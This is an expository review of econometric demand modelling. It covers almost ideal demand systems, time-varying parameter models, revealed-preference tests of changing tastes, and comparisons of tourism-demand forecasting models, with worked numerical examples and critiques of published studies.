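wᵢ = αᵢ + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ ln pⱼ + βᵢ ln(x/P)

Here wᵢ is the budget share of destination i, pⱼ is the price of destination j, x is total spending and P is a price index. Most researchers use a linear version in which ln P is the average of the log prices, weighted by budget shares.

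Theory puts three restrictions on the coefficients. The shares must add up to one (adding up). An equal percentage rise in all prices and in the budget must leave the shares unchanged (homogeneity). The effect of Spanish prices on France's share must equal the effect of French prices on Spain's share, so γᵢⱼ = γⱼᵢ (symmetry). Li and Song point out that a single demand equation can't be used to test symmetry or adding up.

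The elasticity of demand with respect to total spending is

1 + βᵢ/wᵢ

so it changes with the budget share even if every coefficient is fixed. If β is 0.05, the elasticity is 1.5 for a destination with 10% of the budget and 1.2 for one with 25%. The system thus allows non-homothetic preferences without any change in tastes.

The share equation above is the static version. The error correction version is

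Δwᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼ Δln pⱼ + bᵢ Δln(x/P) − λᵢ × (last year's gap in wᵢ)

The time-varying versions let the coefficients of either equation follow random walks.

Li and colleagues compared all four using UK residents' spending in Western Europe from 1972 to 2000, divided among France, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and a group of 17 other countries. The static system failed the test of symmetry. The error correction system passed the tests of homogeneity and symmetry separately, and passed them jointly at a more lenient threshold. The static system had mainly left out slow adjustment, but a researcher who looked only at its results might have concluded that travellers had inconsistent or changing preferences.

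Li and colleagues' time-varying estimates are harder to interpret as preferences. The spending elasticities moved most in the early 1980s, rising sharply for France, Italy and Spain and falling for Portugal. Li and colleagues link movements in that period to the global recession. But each equation has eight changing coefficients, and the plots begin in 1980, when the filter had processed only nine annual observations. Large swings would be likely at that point even if tastes were constant. Greece's elasticity declined gradually over the whole period, which is harder to attribute to noise from the start of the sample.

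Because the sample was short, Li and colleagues also had to estimate the time-varying equations one at a time, without imposing symmetry. In the final long-run estimates, a 10% rise in French prices raises Spain's budget share by 2.6 percentage points, while a 10% rise in Spanish prices raises France's share by only 0.4 points. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the underlying coefficients differ by about 3.5 standard errors. No single set of consistent preferences would produce both responses, so the coefficients' paths can't be read directly as the changing tastes of a typical traveller. Li and colleagues say the reasons for the movements remain unclear, and they regard forecasting as the method's main contribution.

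### Do changing tastes improve forecasts of budget shares?

To test the forecasts, Li and colleagues estimated the systems on data up to 1996 and forecast the shares for 1997 to 2000. The first three columns below show MAPEs for the levels of the shares. The last column shows the mean absolute error for changes in the shares, in percentage points.

| System | 1 year ahead | 4 years ahead | All horizons | Changes, all horizons |
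|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, fixed | 10.3 | 20.7 | 14.0 | 0.79 |
| Static, time-varying | 7.9 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 0.77 |
| Error correction, fixed | 6.3 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 0.48 |
| Error correction, time-varying | 6.1 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 0.37 |
| Static, fixed, with theory | 14.6 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 0.85 |
| Error correction, fixed, with theory | 5.8 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 0.31 |

Letting the static system's coefficients change over time cut its overall error by about a fifth. Once the system included error correction, letting them change reduced it only from 11.5% to 11.2%. Some of the apparent drift in the static system's coefficients was therefore probably due to consumers adjusting slowly to prices and budgets.

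The fixed error correction system with homogeneity and symmetry imposed, which assumes constant preferences, was the most accurate one year ahead and the best overall at forecasting changes. The test covers only four years, with a single four-year-ahead forecast for each destination, so the small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Even so, these results give little reason to believe that a forecaster of UK travel in the late 1990s needed to allow for changing tastes.

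### Gasoline and electricity

*Evidence of a Shift in the Short-Run Price Elasticity of Gasoline Demand* (Hughes, Knittel and Sperling, 2008) compares US gasoline demand in two five-year periods with similar price rises, 1975–80 and 2001–06. In its basic model, the price elasticity fell in size from −0.34 to −0.04, while the income elasticity was about 0.5 in both periods.

Hughes and colleagues then tested whether other factors explained the difference. The recession might have reduced driving in the earlier period, so they added unemployment, inflation and interest rates, which shrank that period's estimate to −0.21. In the later period, strong demand might have pushed up prices and masked how drivers responded to them. To allow for this, they used only the price changes associated with disruptions to US oil production, mainly from hurricanes in 2005, and obtained −0.08. The difference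 between the two estimates is still statistically significant.

The explanations they suggest mostly concern people's circumstances. Suburban growth had lengthened journeys, more households had two commuters, and public transport carried a smaller share of travel. A driver with no bus to take may dislike high prices as much as ever but have no way to avoid them. Rising incomes are a less likely cause, because within each period drivers became more sensitive to price as incomes rose, the opposite of what happened to the household in the travel example.

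Better fuel economy could also have contributed, by making fuel a smaller part of the cost of driving. The average car travelled about 15 miles per gallon in 1980 and 20 in 2000. With gasoline at $2.50 a gallon, a 10% price rise adds 1.7 cents to the cost of a mile at 15 miles per gallon and 1.25 cents at 20. If drivers respond to cents per mile, the elasticity would fall by about a quarter. That would explain only part of the change, because even the smallest fall in the estimates, from −0.21 to −0.08, is more than 60%. Hughes and colleagues argue instead that giving up a mile of driving saves less fuel in a more efficient car. This is less convincing because an elasticity measures percentages, and 10% less driving saves 10% of the fuel in either car.

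Other studies disagree even about the direction of the change. *An estimation of U.S. gasoline demand* (Park and Zhao, 2010) uses data for 1976 to 2008 and finds that the price elasticity rose in the late 1970s, fell until 1987 and rose again after 2000. Park and Zhao suggest that the elasticity varies with gasoline's share of income and with how much of a necessity gasoline is. As in the almost ideal demand system (AIDS), the elasticity can change with the budget share while tastes stay fixed. *Modeling gasoline demand in the United States* reports that state-level demand became more elastic over time. The studies use different periods, data and methods, and a change whose direction depends on the method is poor evidence about drivers' preferences.

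Both households and firms use electricity, so *Time-varying Long-run Income and Output Elasticities of Electricity Demand* distinguishes the response to income from the response to output. A national elasticity combines the two, so it can change even if neither group's elasticity does. For example, if the elasticity is 0.6 for households and 1.2 for factories, the national figure falls from 0.96 to 0.84 when factories' share of consumption drops from 60% to 40%.

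A time-varying VAR of total energy use measures individual tastes even less directly. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) models US energy use, economic activity and oil prices from 1976 to 2024. It estimates the rebound effect, which is the share of an expected energy saving that is lost because cheaper energy services lead people and firms to use more of them. If a new technology should cut energy use by 5% but use falls by only 3.5%, the rebound is 30%. The estimated rebound was close to 100% after about three years in most periods. It was largest in the 1990s, when some estimates exceeded 100%, meaning that energy use ended up higher than before.

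These estimates combine the responses of households, firms and energy prices. Santetti also treats any fall in energy use that past data, current activity and oil prices don't explain as a gain in efficiency, so a mild winter could count as one. Before estimating the model, Santetti removed the long-run trends from energy use and prices. In a stable model of detrended data, the effect of every shock eventually fades to zero, so the formula eventually gives a rebound of 100%. The changes between decades may be informative about the economy, but they are not evidence that consumers came to want more energy.

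### Testing whether prices alone can explain purchases

A more direct approach is to test whether any fixed set of preferences could explain what people bought. The test requires no demand equation, so a wrong functional form can't make stable tastes appear to change. It relies on revealed preference, the idea that someone who buys one basket when they could have afforded another prefers the first.

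Suppose cigarettes cost £2 a packet and a smoker with £100 buys 20 packets and £60 of other goods. Later the price of cigarettes falls to £1.50, other prices stay the same, and the smoker, now with £92, buys 10 packets and £77 of other goods. The old basket would now have cost £90, so the smoker could have bought it again but chose the new one. The new basket would have cost £97 at the old prices, so the smoker could have bought it the first time but chose the old one. No fixed preferences explain both choices.

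Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, measure the smallest change in tastes that would remove such contradictions. They write utility in year t as

uₜ = v(q, z) + αₜq

where q is tobacco, z is other goods and v stays fixed. A fall in α lowers the value of each extra cigarette, much as a tax would. In the example, the choices become consistent if the smoker behaves as though the later price were just over £1.70. The change in taste is then equivalent to a tax of about 20p a packet.

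They applied the method to British household surveys from 1980 to 2000, following people who were 25 to 35 years old in 1980. They grouped these people by education and how heavily they smoked, then estimated what each group would have bought if its income had not grown. This adjustment matters because when a household can afford far more than before, its old choices don't show how it ranks the new basket against the old one. The same problem would weaken a test on travel spending, which grew strongly.

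Rising tobacco prices alone could not explain the fall in purchases for any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes shifted further away from tobacco for the more educated than for the less educated. Among heavy smokers, the difference between education groups was not significant, and in several years no significant change in tastes was needed to explain the purchases of the less educated. Surveys showed growing awareness over the same period that smoking causes heart disease, which fits the pattern, although Adams and colleagues did not test that link.

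The method gives only the minimum change in preferences needed to explain the data. If the price in the example had risen to £2.50 and the smoker's budget to £110, buying 10 packets and £85 of other goods would have been consistent with fixed preferences, no matter how much of the fall health fears had caused. The survey also interviewed different people each time, so the results depend on the assumption that the heavier smokers in each education group remained the heavier smokers. The estimates compare every group with the less educated heavy smokers of 1980, so they include lasting differences between groups as well as changes over time.

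Adams and colleagues proved that a change in taste for a single good can explain any record of prices and purchases, as long as the quantity of that good is never the same twice. A researcher can therefore reject fixed preferences but can't confirm that taste was the cause, because a taste term will also capture anything else that affected purchases. Drifting regression coefficients are similarly flexible, so both methods need outside evidence, such as surveys of what people know or want, to show that tastes changed.

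### When the cause matters

A hotel group forecasting how much UK travellers will spend in France next year can often ignore why a coefficient changed. If the income elasticity has fallen to 1.3 and stays there, the forecast is the same whether travellers' tastes changed or a marketing campaign ended. The cause matters to a forecaster mainly when it may soon reverse. For example, if full hotels have held spending down, the estimated elasticity will be too low once new hotels open.

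A French tourist board deciding whether to subsidise prices needs to know why the estimated price elasticity is low. With the final short-run estimate of −0.59, a 5% price cut would raise real spending by about 3% but reduce spending in pounds by about 2%. Li and colleagues advise tourism businesses to compete through distinctive products and added value instead, which is sensible if travellers have become richer and less concerned about price. If the estimate is low because more of them are on business, a discount aimed at holidaymakers could still work. If the hotels are full, the board should encourage new ones, since neither discounts nor better products would bring in many more visitors.

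The same applies to taxes. Cutting US gasoline consumption by 2% in the short run would require a price rise of about 6% at the elasticity of the late 1970s, but about 60% at that of 2001–06. If drivers stopped responding because they had no alternative to the car, better public transport could make a tax more effective. For tobacco, Adams and colleagues found that the tastes of heavy smokers who also drank heavily, measured by willingness to pay, changed very little during two decades of health warnings, whatever the smokers' education. They suggest that restrictions such as smoking bans in pubs may be more useful for this group.

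## Which models forecast tourism demand best in direct comparisons?

In direct comparisons of econometric models of tourism demand, time-varying parameter (TVP) models have the best record, especially for forecasts one period ahead. Static regressions usually do worst, but a few countries account for much of their poor average. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, which cover visitors to Denmark, UK travel to five countries and visitor spending in 25 destinations.

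### Denmark

In 2003 Song, Witt and Jensen compared six econometric models of tourism to Denmark from six countries. They estimated the models on annual data for 1969–93 and forecast 1994–97. Song, Smeral and colleagues later listed the TVP model as the most accurate, while Li, Song and Witt later put the static regression first. The ranks that Li, Song and Witt give for each horizon, based on the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), explain the difference. These ranks run from 1 to 8 because the comparison also included two benchmarks that use only past demand.

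| Model | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static regression | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TVP | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| VAR | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Wickens–Breusch ECM | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reduced ADLM | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Johansen ECM | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The TVP model forecast best only at one year ahead, and the static regression forecast best at every longer horizon. In their description of the study, Li, Wong and colleagues also rank the TVP model first at one year ahead, and above average overall.

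The test was small. It covered four years, which allows at most 24 one-year-ahead forecasts (four for each origin country) and only six four-year-ahead forecasts, all for 1997.

Another Danish study shows how easily such rankings change. Witt, Song and Louvieris (2003), in *Statistical Testing in Forecasting Model Selection*, used data for the same country and years, and forecast one to three years ahead. Li, Song and Witt's ranking for this study puts the reduced ADLM first overall, the VAR second, the TVP model fifth and the static regression, previously first, sixth of eight. The static regression probably fell because of details such as the choice of variables or how the errors were averaged.

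Witt, Song and Louvieris also tested whether the forecasts were biased and whether they predicted the direction of change. The TVP model did consistently well one year ahead, but at two and three years the best model depended on the criterion. Witt, Song and Wanhill compared models for forecasting visitors' spending in Denmark and chose the VAR. The best model therefore differed across three Danish comparisons, and it was never the TVP model.

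### UK spending in five countries

Li, Wong and colleagues compared ten models of UK residents' spending in France, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Their two TVP models came first and second overall. The TVP-ECM had a MAPE of 0.191, compared with 0.312 for the reduced ADLM, 0.450 for the VAR and 0.767 for the static regression.

These figures are hard to interpret, because an average error of 0.19% would be implausibly small and an error of 77% for the static regression would be implausibly large. The errors in forecasting growth help to identify the scale. One year ahead, a model's error in the logarithm of spending should be nearly the same as its error in growth, because the forecaster already knows last year's spending. For the long-run TVP model, the average growth error is 0.054 and the MAPE for the level is 0.206, so the divisor in the MAPE must have averaged about 0.054/0.206 =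 0.26. The same calculation for the other nine models gives between 0.23 and 0.33.

These are plausible values for the logarithm of a spending index that has grown from 1 in a base year to about 1.3, so the MAPEs seem to be fractions of logged spending. If so, the typical one-year-ahead error in spending itself was about 5% for the long-run TVP model, 10% for the reduced ADLM and 22% for the static regression.

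Dividing by a logarithm distorts the averages, because the logarithm is close to zero when spending is close to its base-year level. An error of 0.05 is 12% of the logarithm when the index is 1.5, but about 100% when it is 1.05. A destination where spending has grown little can therefore dominate the average. The static regression's MAPE was 1.99 for Portugal and 1.08 for Greece, but between 0.19 and 0.32 for the other three countries. The table shows the averages with and without Portugal and Greece. It also shows the average error in forecasting growth, which does not have this problem.

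| Model | Level, five countries | Level, France, Italy and Spain | Growth, five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVP-ECM | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.075 |
| Long-run TVP | 0.202 | 0.141 | 0.092 |
| Reduced ADLM | 0.312 | 0.215 | 0.093 |
| Johansen ECM | 0.335 | 0.312 | 0.105 |
| Engle–Granger ECM | 0.372 | 0.168 | 0.092 |
| VAR | 0.450 | 0.335 | 0.111 |
| Static regression | 0.767 | 0.255 | 0.155 |

Without Portugal and Greece, the static regression moves from last place to fifth of ten, ahead of the VAR and the Johansen ECM. It did forecast those two countries badly, with growth errors of 24 and 19 percentage points compared with 10 to 13 elsewhere, but the MAPE exaggerates how much worse it was.

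The TVP models' lead is also smaller for growth. The TVP-ECM's error is 39% lower than the reduced ADLM's for levels but 19% lower for growth. The long-run TVP model forecast growth best one year ahead, with an error of 5.4 points, but ranked seventh two years ahead. The TVP-ECM ranked first or second at every horizon on both measures.

These differences are untested and rest on at most eight forecasts per country at each horizon.

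### Visitor spending in 25 destinations

Song, Smeral and colleagues ran a much wider comparison with quarterly data. They modelled foreign visitors' total spending in 25 countries or country groups, and measured income as the average GDP of each destination's main source markets. They estimated the models on data from 1980, where available, to the first quarter of 2005, then forecast the next eight quarters using actual incomes and prices. The table shows MAPEs in per cent.

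| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVP | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| Johansen ECM | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Reduced ADLM | 7.6 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| VAR | 7.9 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 16.6 |
| Static regression | 17.0 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

The TVP model was the most accurate econometric model at every horizon, although a seasonal no-change forecast beat it at four and eight quarters. The eight-quarter result is the least reliable, because it uses only one forecast per country, and all 25 are for the first quarter of 2007. An event that affected many countries in that quarter could have changed the ranking.

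The results again varied widely between countries. One quarter ahead, the static regression's error was 51% for Brazil, 37% for Belgium and Luxembourg, and 32% for Greece and India. For Denmark, however, it was the most accurate of the seven models, with an error of 4.2% compared with 4.4% for the ECM and 6.0% for the TVP model. It also beat the TVP model for New Zealand.

Twenty-five destinations and two error measures give 50 rankings at each horizon. One quarter ahead, the TVP model came first in 20 of them, the VAR in six, the static regression in three, and the ECM and reduced ADLM in two each. The two benchmarks won the other 17. Four quarters ahead, the reduced ADLM came first in 12 and the TVP model in only three. The TVP model still had a much smaller average error and made fewer very large errors than the ADLM, whose MAPE was 28% for Brazil and 26% for Greece.

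### Tests of equal forecast accuracy

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two models' losses, such as their squared or absolute errors, in each period. Call the average difference d̄, its estimated variance over time V and the number of forecasts n. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

For forecasts several periods ahead, V must also allow for correlation between successive differences. Year-ahead forecasts made in March and June share nine months of shocks, so their errors tend to be similar.

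Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold adapted the test for small samples. For forecasts h periods ahead, they multiply DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compare the result with Student's t distribution, which requires a larger statistic when there are few forecasts.

Suppose the first model's absolute error exceeds the second's by 3, −1, 2, 4, −2, 3, 1 and 2 percentage points in eight quarters. The average difference is 1.5 and the variance is 3.75, so DM = 1.5/√(3.75/8) = 2.19. In a large sample, this would be significant at the 5% level, where the threshold is 1.96. With only eight forecasts, the correction reduces the statistic to 2.05 and the threshold rises to 2.36. The second model has therefore not shown a significant advantage, even though it was more accurate in six of the eight quarters. With only five forecasts, each four quarters ahead, the correction would multiply the statistic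 by 0.28, so a test on a single country would be almost useless.

Song, Smeral and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting a single test for each pair of models across all destinations. Positive values of the test statistic favour the TVP model, and values above about 2 are significant at the 5% level.

| TVP model compared with | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
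| Static regression | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Reduced ADLM | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| VAR | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Johansen ECM | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The TVP model was significantly better than every other econometric model up to three quarters ahead. At four quarters, it was significantly better only than the static regression and the reduced ADLM. It was significantly better than both benchmarks only at one quarter. The eight-quarter forecasts were too few to test.

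These results may overstate the evidence, because all the countries share the same eight quarters, and a rise in the euro or a recession in a large source market affects many destinations at once. If the test treats the 25 countries as independent, but the loss differences for any two countries have a correlation of 0.2, the true variance of the average is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times as large as the test assumes, and every statistic should be divided by √5.8 ≈ 2.4. One quarter ahead, the statistic against the static regression would fall from 5.1 to 2.1 and still be significant, but the one against the ECM would fall from 2.5 to 1.0 and no longer be significant.

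A study of Thailand also supports the TVP model. In *Is the Time-Varying Parameter Model the Preferred Approach to Tourism Demand Forecasting?* (2009), Shen, Li and Song compared it with a static regression for visitors from seven countries. The TVP model forecast better for all seven, and they concluded that allowing parameters to change can significantly improve accuracy. But the static regression is a weak benchmark that an error correction model might also have beaten, so the result doesn't show that better forecasts required changing coefficients.

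### The 2005 review

Li, Song and Witt counted how often each type of model finished in the top two across 22 forecasting studies, treating each forecast horizon as a separate comparison.

| Model | Top two | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVP | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| Structural time series with explanatory variables | 10 | 16 | 63% |
| Reduced ADLM | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| Johansen ECM | 10 | 33 | 30% |
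| VAR | 5 | 19 | 26% |
| Static regression | 4 | 17 | 24% |
| Wickens–Breusch ECM | 0 | 14 | 0% |

If eight models were equally good, each would finish in the top two 25% of the time by chance. The static regression and the VAR finished in the top two no more often than that. The VAR was also the least consistent of the seven, with overall ranks between second and ninth.

The TVP model's 15 comparisons come from only five studies. One study of Thailand supplies five of them, and the model ranked in the top two in all five. Two Danish studies, one by Song, Witt and Jensen and the other by Witt, Song and Louvieris, supply another seven, and the model ranked in the top two in four of those. For forecasts one year ahead, it ranked in the top two in all five studies, but at longer horizons it did so in only six of ten comparisons.

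The choice of error measure also affects the rankings. Li, Song and Witt found that the MAPE and measures based on squared errors gave the same ranking in only 32 of 117 cases. In the study of 25 destinations, the reduced ADLM had the lowest MAPE for Mexico one quarter ahead, at 4.9%, while the static regression came fourth with 5.4%. On the root mean square percentage error, which gives large errors more weight, the static regression came first with 6.2% and the ADLM second with 6.8%. The ADLM was closer on average but made larger mistakes in its worst quarters. A hotel whose losses rise in proportion to its empty rooms might therefore prefer the ADLM, while an airport that can absorb small errors but not large ones might prefer the static regression.

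### Do changing elasticities explain the TVP model's advantage?

A TVP model can forecast better than a static regression even if travellers' responses to income and prices never change. Its coefficients, including the seasonal intercepts in the study of 25 destinations, adjust in response to recent errors that a static regression would repeat.

The static regression's errors in that study look like mistakes of this kind. Its MAPE rises only from 17.0% at a horizon of one quarter to 17.7% at eight. With the actual incomes and prices, it produces nearly the same forecast for a given quarter however much recent demand data the forecaster has.

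The two error measures also show whether the errors stay the same size from quarter to quarter. The mean of the squared errors equals the square of the average error size plus the variance of the sizes, so

spread = √(RMSPE² − MAPE²)

The table applies this formula to four countries where the static regression's one-quarter errors were particularly steady.

| Country | Static regression, MAPE | Static regression, spread | TVP model, MAPE |
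|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 51.5% | 5.9 points | 6.2% |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 37.5% | 5.3 points | 5.2% |
| United States | 20.8% | 4.4 points | 3.4% |
| Portugal | 10.9% | 2.1 points | 3.2% |

Errors of such similar size probably had the same sign. If so, a forecaster who corrected for the average of the last few errors could have removed most of the error without changing any elasticity. The corrected forecasts for these four countries might have been about as accurate as the TVP model's. Errors varied more elsewhere. For France, the average error was 11.1% and the spread was 9.3 points, so this correction would have helped less.

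Models with fixed elasticities also forecast better when they use recent demand. One quarter ahead, the TVP model's average error was 11.8 points lower than the static regression's. The Johansen ECM, whose coefficients are fixed, had an average error 10.0 points lower than the static regression's. Changing elasticities could explain at most the remaining 1.8 points, and some of that may come from the moving seasonal pattern.

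To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare four versions of the same equation.

| Intercept | Elasticities | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Static regression |
| Moving | Fixed | Structural time series model with explanatory variables |
| Fixed | Moving | TVP model with a fixed intercept |
| Moving | Moving | TVP model with a moving intercept |

All four versions would need the same explanatory variables, seasonal treatment, estimation periods and test periods. If the second version forecast as well as the fourth, the advantage would come from the moving intercept. If the fourth were clearly better, the changing elasticities would be improving the forecasts.

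The test would also need periods in which income or prices changed sharply. Suppose the logarithm of the income index is 0.25 and spending is 5% above the forecast. The model can fit this by raising the intercept by 0.05 or the income elasticity by 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If income grows by 2% the next year, the higher intercept adds 5.0% to the forecast and the higher elasticity adds 5.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. If income grew by 10%, the figures would be 5.0% and 6.9%, and the test would have a better chance of distinguishing the two adjustments.

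### The nearest existing tests

Shen, Li and Song (2009) used a similar design in *Effect of seasonality treatment on the forecasting performance of tourism demand models*. They forecast quarterly holiday visits by UK residents to seven countries from 1997 to 2004, with 32 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for each country. Their TVP model used fixed seasonal dummies, unlike the TVP model in the study of 25 destinations.

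This TVP model had the highest MAPE of all nine models at one, two and three quarters ahead. One quarter ahead, its error was 4.5%, compared with 2.6% for the Johansen ECM, 4.0% for the VAR and 4.2% for the reduced ADLM. The ECM was significantly better than the TVP model at every horizon except four quarters. The seasonal intercept may therefore have been essential to the TVP model's success in the other study. However, the two studies also cover different countries and periods, and one forecasts visits while the other forecasts spending.

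The comparison also included a structural time series model with fixed elasticities and a level and seasonal pattern that change over time. It was significantly more accurate than the TVP model at one, two and three quarters ahead (equal-accuracy test statistics of 4.9, 4.9 and 2.9), but the two did not differ significantly at four or eight quarters.

This is weaker evidence against changing elasticities than it appears. Shen, Li and Song reported results for the structural model with income and prices for only Australia, Canada and Spain, because none of the explanatory variables was significant for France, Greece, Italy or the United States. Averaged over all horizons, its MAPE was close to the TVP model's for Australia (6.2% against 6.3%) and Spain (1.2% against 1.1%). Nearly all of its advantage comes from Canada, where its error was 3.9% and the TVP model's was 10.0%. The structural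 model's moving seasonal pattern, which the TVP model lacked, may also explain the result.

The size of these errors is uncertain too. For France, every model's average error was about 2% or less, which seems too low for quarterly visits over eight years. The errors may again be percentages of logged values. If so, the actual errors in visitor numbers were considerably larger.

The comparison of UK spending in five countries provides some evidence that letting coefficients change improves forecasts. The TVP-ECM differs from the Engle–Granger ECM mainly in that its short-run coefficients change over time. Neither model's equation for France has an intercept. The table shows their average errors in forecasting growth, in percentage points.

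| Country | Engle–Granger ECM | TVP-ECM |
|---|---|---|
| France | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Greece | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Italy | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Portugal | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| Spain | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The changing coefficients reduced the average error from 9.2 to 7.5 points, though more than half of the improvement came from Portugal. Without Portugal, the error fell from 7.9 to 7.1 points. Even here, a changing coefficient can have the same effect as an intercept. If income grows by about 2.5% every year, raising its elasticity from 2 to 3 adds about 2.5 points to each year's growth forecast, whatever caused demand to grow faster.

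A 2011 model by Song, Li and colleagues allows a more direct test because it lets the elasticities, trend and seasonal pattern all change. They found that it forecast arrivals in Hong Kong from four countries more accurately than either a structural model with fixed elasticities or an ordinary TVP model. This suggests that letting elasticities change can improve forecasts from a model whose level already changes, at least in one destination.

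### Short test periods and overlapping authors

The three main comparisons test forecasts over four years, eight years and eight quarters. Adding countries provides more forecasts but not more kinds of economic conditions. A model that adapts quickly may do well if the test period begins after demand has shifted, but badly if unusual quarters are followed by a return to normal. An eight-quarter test is too short to show how often each situation occurs.

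The same researchers also produced most of the evidence. Haiyan Song co-wrote all three comparisons, the Thai study and the 2005 review, and Gang Li and Stephen Witt co-wrote several of them. Members of this group wrote four of the five TVP studies in the review. The group has also published unfavourable results, including the TVP model's poor performance with fixed seasonal dummies, so there is no reason to suspect selective reporting. But researchers who work together tend to use similar variables, dummies and software settings, and a choice that happens to suit the TVP model could favour it in several studies.

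Wu's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Does The Inclusion of Climate Variables Improve Tourism Demand Forecasting Performance?*, offers a partial check from outside the group. Wu used data from 1994 to 2017 to forecast quarterly visits to the UK from seven countries, one to four quarters ahead, with an ADLM, a VAR, a TVP model and several other methods. The best model varied with the country of origin. Combining forecasts from several models was generally more accurate than relying on one.

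Recent forecasting competitions have not shown which econometric model is best. *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery* (Song, Li and Wu, 2026) covers a contest based on ex ante forecasts of Chinese outbound travel. The winning entry for central forecasts, described in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* (Li and Ruan, 2026), combined many models with the forecasters' judgement about the recovery. Its success is evidence for that combination, but it doesn't show whether a TVP model would have beaten an ECM or a VAR given the same information.

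## Do econometric models beat forecasts made from past demand alone?

In the largest comparison on tourism data, pure time-series methods, which use only past demand, were more accurate than econometric models. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) tested both kinds on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series from tourism bodies and earlier academic studies. The econometric models included ADLMs, VARs and time-varying parameter (TVP) models. For yearly data, even naive forecasts were hard to beat. Haiyan Song, who co-wrote most of the studies that favour TVP models, also co-wrote this one, so the result doesn't come from opponents of econometric forecasting.

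The competition also tested forecast intervals. A 95% interval should contain the actual value about 95% of the time. On monthly and quarterly data, three fully automated time-series methods gave accurate central forecasts, and the intervals from two of them contained the actual values about as often as they should.

### How past demand forecasts future demand

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of demand and moves it part of the way towards each new observation. If the level is 100, actual demand is 110 and the smoothing weight is 0.4, the new level is 104, which is also the next forecast. Fuller versions update a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same way. The method resembles a TVP model in which only the intercept changes over time.

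Seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models combine last year's seasonal pattern with recent changes. In a simple version, the forecast for this summer is last summer's demand plus a share of the latest year-on-year change. If demand was 200 last summer and rose by 10 from last spring to this spring, a share of 0.7 gives a forecast of 200 + 0.7 × 10 = 207.

Forecasts made from past demand alone leave out income and prices, but past demand already reflects their past effects. An econometric model can improve on these forecasts only if income and prices contain information about future demand that hasn't yet shown up in demand.

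The R package Tcomp contains the competition's demand series and results for four simple methods. The table shows the methods' MAPEs in per cent, averaged over the whole test period. The no-change figures match the published ones exactly, but the others come from later software and differ from the competition's own scores. The Theta method adds part of the past trend to an exponential smoothing forecast.

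| Method | Monthly, 1–24 months ahead | Quarterly, 1–8 quarters ahead | Yearly, 1–4 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (seasonal for monthly and quarterly data) | 22.6 | 16.5 | 23.6 |
| Exponential smoothing | 21.1 | 15.3 | 24.9 |
| Theta | 22.4 | 15.9 | 23.3 |
| ARIMA | 26.1 | 16.5 | 30.6 |

For yearly data, only Theta beat the no-change forecast overall, and no method beat it one year ahead. Half of the yearly series have 27 observations or fewer, counting the four test years, and the shortest has 11. With so little data, even a trend is hard to estimate. The size of Theta's advantage also depends on the error measure. Its error is only 1% lower than the no-change forecast's on the MAPE, but 9% lower on the mean absolute scaled error.

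Other researchers can't repeat the econometric part of the competition because the explanatory variables are not public. *Tourism competition data* (freerangestats.info, 2016), by a forecaster who works on New Zealand's official tourism forecasts, explains that the organisers received the data on restrictive terms. It also says that the competition influenced how New Zealand makes those forecasts. In the post's test on the quarterly series, the average of an exponential smoothing forecast and an ARIMA forecast was more accurate than either alone.

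### The benchmarks in the study of 25 destinations

Song and colleagues' comparison of visitor spending in 25 destinations was more favourable to econometric models, at least at short horizons. It included two benchmarks that use only past spending. The table shows the benchmarks' MAPEs beside those of the TVP model, the best of the five econometric models.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
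|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVP | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Seasonal no change | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

The no-change error hardly varies over the first four horizons because the forecast is the same at each of them. For example, the forecast for this summer's spending is last summer's figure, whether it is made one quarter ahead or four. One quarter ahead, the no-change forecast leaves out three more recent quarters, which the TVP model can use. Four quarters ahead, last summer's figure is the latest available, so this disadvantage disappears.

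The country results show the same reversal. One quarter ahead, the TVP model had a lower MAPE than the no-change forecast in 19 of the 25 destinations. Four quarters ahead, its MAPE was lower in only seven, even though it used the actual incomes and prices.

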